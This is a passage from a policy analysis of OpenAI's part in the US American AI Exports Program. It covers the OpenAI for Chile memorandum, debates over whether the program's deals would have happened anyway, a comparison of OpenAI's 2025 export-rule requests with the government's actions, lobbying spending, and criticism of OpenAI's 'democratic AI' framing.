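OpenAI describes itself as "an anchor partner" of the program. The call for proposals lists no such role, so OpenAI most likely means it is the anchor member of at least one selected consortium. Because OpenAI mainly sells models and applications, any consortium it leads would also have to include the main supplier of the chips and cloud capacity.

OpenAI used the phrase on 17 November 2026, when it announced OpenAI for Chile, a memorandum of understanding with the Chilean science ministry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, describes the terms. The two sides will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork and training civil servants to use it safely. OpenAI could also give start-ups technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and draw up a first work plan, and the parties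 will agree later on what each provides.

The memorandum is not binding, and OpenAI wrote that it "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". The announced terms do not include a data center, so the chip rules have little effect on the agreement, and Chile is at most trying out the software at the top of the stack.

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, presented the agreement as a bigger step. *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026), a report by the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa, says she described Chile as the first Latin American country to establish this kind of direct collaboration. So far, though, the two sides have only agreed to work out what a further agreement would cover. It could still lead to business for OpenAI, since civil servants who learn to work with ChatGPT may want to keep using it.

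### Would these deals happen anyway?

Before Commerce had selected anyone for the program, Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the government risks taking credit for sales American companies would have made anyway. They think the program's strategic aim is sound but object to its design. Commerce asked companies to choose their own markets, named no priority countries and described its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. The first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American suppliers were already well established.

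They would have Commerce test for "additionality", or whether federal support changes what happens. A company would have to identify the obstacle blocking a deal and explain how the government could remove it. Support would go mainly to large countries that might otherwise commit to Chinese technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had made a similar recommendation in December, urging Commerce to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver by itself.

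Commerce's call for proposals partly addresses the problem. A package generally has a stronger case if demand is proven and if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between US technology and that of a country of concern. This is close to what Winter-Levy and Tawil want, but it is only a preference, and Commerce can still select packages for any foreign market. GPPi adds that such broad discretion leaves room for cronyism.

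An American foothold in Chile has some strategic value, because Latin America is one of the regions where Winter-Levy and Tawil see China trying to make its AI the default. It is less clear what obstacle the program removed for OpenAI there. OpenAI signed the memorandum within about a day of the first selections. It had reached its agreement with Malta in May, when Commerce was still accepting applications, so it evidently does not need a federal program to persuade a government to accept training or subscriptions.

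Large data centers, however, can require the US government's help, because a company cannot negotiate a change in export policy or offer a foreign government a closer relationship with Washington. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept that some deals need this help. OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi did, but the US and the UAE reached their agreement two months before Trump ordered the program's creation. OpenAI's largest projects can therefore need official support, but the government can provide it without the program.

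The administration justifies the program by the long-term value of getting American technology in place first. Announcing the call for proposals, William Kimmitt, the under secretary who heads the International Trade Administration, said the program would support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure "is built on American technology, standards, and values". US officials worry about repeating the experience of 5G, where Chinese companies equipped many countries' mobile networks before the United States had a convincing alternative. On this view, winning deals that would otherwise be lost justifies supporting a few that would have happened anyway.

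The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, makes an economic argument in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. It says American companies have about half of the world semiconductor market and make roughly three quarters of their sales abroad. These figures are good evidence that exports matter to the industry, but weaker evidence that it needs the program, because American chipmakers reached that position without it.

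The government's endorsement can also put buyers off. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the program's success may depend on meeting demands for AI sovereignty, broadly, a country's control over the AI it relies on. Winter-Levy and Tawil point to France, which put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, then moved it to a French provider after years of controversy over possible American access. OpenAI has promised its partner countries sovereignty over their data, and a package promoted by American diplomats may make that promise harder to believe.

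Washington gave those countries another reason for caution in 2026, when it told Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 model. Brookings said the administration had "set fire to its own strategy". The government later lifted the restrictions, according to GPPi, but a ministry that builds services on OpenAI's models now has to plan for the possibility that Washington will cut off access.

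## What did OpenAI ask the government for, and did it get it?

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to keep the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, let more countries into the top tier and end the caps on each country's computing power. The administration removed both the caps and the tiers. OpenAI also wanted controls on chip exports to China to stay strict, but the government loosened them in January 2026. The changes have mostly helped OpenAI's projects abroad, but there is little evidence that OpenAI caused them.

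### The March 2025 submission

Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, set out the company's position in a submission to the White House office preparing the AI Action Plan. OpenAI thought export policy should both keep chips away from China and aim at "winning diffusion", which meant getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI.

OpenAI proposed "maintaining the AI diffusion rule's three-tiered framework", so it did not want the rule scrapped. The American Action Forum, a think tank that compared submissions, read the proposal the same way. But OpenAI would have sorted countries very differently:

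- **Tier I** would include American allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a fairly low risk of diversion.
- **Tier II** would shrink to countries with a history of letting American chips or other technology reach Tier III. They would face stricter security requirements and have a clear route into Tier I.
- **Tier III**, meaning China and a few countries aligned with it, would remain under strict controls. The government could extend these to chips needed for large-scale inference, which means running a finished model.

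OpenAI asked for an end to country caps under the heading of Tier I and proposed the same steps for Tier II, so it seems to have wanted no caps in either tier. It did not separately mention the percentage limits on how much computing power American companies could place abroad. It was lukewarm about controls on model weights, and wrote that these, "if any", should allow American models to spread.

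In return, OpenAI accepted a good deal of security regulation. Data centers in Tier I countries might have to exclude Chinese equipment, refuse work for Chinese military and intelligence services, and stay under the control of companies headquartered in those countries.

A country with no record of diversion and no commitment to democratic principles did not clearly fit any of OpenAI's tiers. OpenAI did not say where it would put the United Arab Emirates.

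### Altman's testimony in May

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, the day after OpenAI for Countries launched. The administration had already said it would drop the Diffusion Rule. The written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) promotes the initiative but contains no request about export rules.

Near the end of the hearing, committee chairman Ted Cruz asked what should replace the rule. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Altman replied, "I also was glad to see that rescinded." He accepted that some constraints would be necessary and repeated the phrase "winning diffusion". He said OpenAI would keep its largest data centers, its training and its core research in the United States, and build "inference centers" with partners abroad.

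In eight weeks, OpenAI went from asking for changes to the rule to welcoming its end. It changed its position after the administration had decided to end the rule, so the testimony is poor evidence that OpenAI pushed for rescission. Its underlying aims changed less, since both times it wanted fewer limits on friendly countries and some continuing controls. Altman's plan to train at home and run models abroad would have fitted the Diffusion Rule fairly well, apart from the limits on quantity.

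### What OpenAI asked for later

OpenAI made no export request in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025). The paper opens with an appeal to the European Union to be ambitious about its planned AI data centers, but its detailed proposals are for the United States. They include a national reserve of computing power, secured by long-term contracts, and special zones with faster permits. By then BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and OpenAI had announced Stargate UAE, so OpenAI had less to ask for.

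OpenAI raised exports again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department was collecting comments on the American AI Exports Program. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025) quotes the comment from Benjamin Schwartz, OpenAI's head of infrastructure partnerships and policy. Schwartz recommended "US-anchored consortia" that would give partner countries a stake in American technology, while "giving American companies a stake in the success of foreign national champions". OpenAI suggested that Commerce's Advocacy Center, which helps American companies compete for foreign government contracts, oversee the effort. It also wanted other countries to align their copyright rules.

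The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) issued on 3 June covers model safety, child protection, education, jobs, deepfakes and the energy use of data centers, but does not mention exports, chips or China. OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive, but the omission is odd because G42 still needed export licenses for Stargate UAE, a requirement BIS lifted five weeks later. On 1 June, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI had written that AI companies have a responsibility to be clear about their policy positions and how they advocate for them. If OpenAI was asking for the July rule, it left that request out of its published agenda.

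### Requests and outcomes

| OpenAI's request | What the government did | Did OpenAI get it? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025: keep three tiers, with more countries in the top one | May 2025: stopped enforcing the tiers; November 2026: repealed them | No, but most countries ended up with easier access |
| March 2025: end country caps | May 2025: stopped enforcing them; November 2026: repealed them | Yes |
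| March 2025: apply stricter rules to countries with a history of diversion | November 2026: required licenses for five countries because of diversion risk | Largely |
| March 2025: favor countries that commit to democratic AI | July 2026: gave the UAE favored status, mostly for military reasons | No |
| March 2025: keep strict chip controls on China and perhaps extend them | January 2026: eased the review of some chip sales; November 2026: restricted remote access | Partly |
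| May 2025: allow inference centers with partner countries | November 2025: approved chips for G42; July 2026: exempted OpenAI and G42 from licenses in the UAE | Yes, in the UAE |
| December 2025: support US-anchored consortia that include foreign companies | April 2026: called for proposals; November 2026: selected the first 33 | Largely, but the government had already planned consortia |

By November 2026 the rules had become quite similar to OpenAI's original proposal. Most allies could buy chips freely, a few countries faced extra checks because of diversion, and China remained restricted. In May 2025 the older chip rules still covered more than 40 countries, according to Georgetown University's CSET.

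The biggest difference is that OpenAI wanted a transparent process for countries to move from Tier II to Tier I, while BIS's exemption for American-owned data centers gives host governments no way to move up.

### The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China

OpenAI had asked that China "continue to be subject to strict export controls", including the existing ones on advanced chips. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed one of the chip controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

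The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the level at which the main chip controls begin. It also sets a limit on memory speed, which excludes the newest chips. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory, which is particularly useful for inference. BIS therefore eased sales of a chip well suited to inference, a use for which OpenAI had suggested tightening controls.

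Exporters must have an American laboratory test the chips before they leave the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS continued to presume that it would deny applications to ship chips to China from third countries or to sell them to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It expected only about 100 additional applications a year, though a single application can cover many chips.

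BIS also required exporters to show that sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. This protects OpenAI as a heavy user of chips, but the condition covers only customers in the United States who will use the chips there. It therefore gives Stargate UAE no priority over Chinese buyers.

### Did OpenAI influence the rules?

The administration could easily have reached the same decision without OpenAI, because many others also wanted the country caps gone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate hearing that the caps had sent 120 countries the message that they could not count on American suppliers. Google objected to "disproportionate burdens" on US cloud companies, as Just Security reported. Nvidia strongly opposed the Diffusion Rule, while Anthropic supported it, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech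 leaders testify to Congress*. Cruz had opposed the rule for months, and the Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

OpenAI alone among these companies made commitment to democratic AI a central test for access, and the government did not adopt that test. OpenAI also wanted to keep chip controls on China strict, whereas Nvidia, by Cruz's account, wanted American chips everywhere, "even in China". The January rule went some way toward Nvidia's position.

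Nvidia's lobbying budget grew to $4.9 million in 2025, seven times its size a year earlier, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The increase doesn't prove that Nvidia's lobbying worked either, and BIS justified the change on national security grounds. But it shows that on chips for China, OpenAI was opposing a company with more at stake.

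OpenAI's federal lobbying has grown quickly. It spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, compared with $1.25 million for Nvidia, $1.97 million for Anthropic and $2 million for Oracle. The industry's spending rose again in the third quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent the most of any big technology company, $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

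These totals don't show how much went to lobbying on exports, because disclosures list the issues a company worked on but give one sum for all of them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) names export controls as a focus of Anthropic's lobbying and mentions meetings with Commerce officials. Press coverage has not similarly tied OpenAI's spending to a particular export bill or rule.

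Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, says in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI and Altman, gave over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterms. It describes the donations as an effort to shape AI regulation generally, so they are not specific evidence about chip exports.

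Shared wording offers slightly more evidence of OpenAI's influence. In December 2025, OpenAI recommended "US-anchored consortia" and mentioned "national champions". In April 2026, Commerce required each consortium to name an "anchor member", as DLA Piper (2026) explains, and made special provision for a "national champion enterprise". But both terms are common in business and industrial policy, and the International Trade Administration had announced its plan for industry-led consortia before OpenAI commented. The Washington Examiner commentary *America has a plan to win the AI export race* attributes the provision for national champions to the July 2025 executive order. If that is right, this idea also predates OpenAI's comment.

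Similar wording in the Action Plan would be just as hard to trace to OpenAI, because the White House (2025) received more than 10,000 comments on the plan and OpenAI's submission allowed the government to reuse its text without attribution.

The best evidence of OpenAI's influence is its access to the government. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had been "working with the US government" on its plans for inference centers abroad. When OpenAI for Countries launched, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that the company would work closely with the government to decide where its technology could go. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, says OpenAI also collaborated with the White House on a June 2026 executive order about voluntary security tests for AI models.

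Officials in Washington clearly listen to OpenAI, and they probably consulted it about a data center built for its use. OpenAI may have helped obtain the July 2026 rule for the UAE, but it did not get special treatment, because the rule gave the same exemption to seven other American companies, including several of its competitors.

### The argument over "democratic AI"

OpenAI argues for exports on the grounds that countries that don't build on American AI will build on Chinese AI. In its March 2025 submission, it warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to manipulate its models or hand over users' data. It also expected China to pressure countries that need AI tools and infrastructure money into using Chinese systems. In December, Schwartz wrote that "every country will end up on one of these two stacks".

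The risk is real, but that prediction is too strong. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft had banned its employees from using DeepSeek's app but had modified DeepSeek's openly published model to remove harmful behavior. An American company can therefore use a Chinese model without adopting the rest of China's technology, and presumably a foreign ministry can too. France also has its own developer, Mistral. The submission had cited DeepSeek as proof that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, but Altman told Cruz it was "not a huge deal".

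Critics see OpenAI's language about democracy as a sales pitch, and they can point to the company's own words. The March submission recommends a "commercial growth lens" and divides the world into a "total addressable market" and a "serviceable" one, terms that companies use to estimate how much they could sell. When Altman told senators how important it was for American companies to win with their products, he acknowledged his own interest, adding, "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit". This commercial motive is a reason to check whether OpenAI applies its democratic standard when doing so would mean losing business, though it does not make the argument wrong.

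OpenAI described its total market as the whole world except China and its few allies, and had a narrower category for countries that prefer democratic AI. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* misreads this and criticizes OpenAI for counting the total market as democratically aligned. The article also asks a better question, which is who gets to define "democratic AI". OpenAI's submission refers to principles "set out by the US government", so Washington would decide.

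In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it prioritizes partners who share its values and defers to governments that are "accountable to their publics" and act within the rule of law. Citizens of the UAE, the first country to join OpenAI for Countries, cannot vote out their rulers. The principles do not rule out working with the UAE, because prioritizing some partners does not exclude others, and a data center is not necessarily a national security partnership. But the UAE does not seem to meet the standard OpenAI uses to promote the program.

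OpenAI can defend the project more easily as a way to extend American influence. At the hearing, Altman often argued that other countries should be "in our orbit" and that the United States gains leverage when the world uses iPhones and Google. On this view, it is better for Abu Dhabi to depend on American chips and models than on Huawei's, whether or not the host country becomes any freer. This argument is coherent and close to the one BIS made in July 2026.

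Some supporters of AI exports would drop the democratic language. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, advised the Commerce Department in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) to promote American AI through its economic and security benefits, "not values-based framing".
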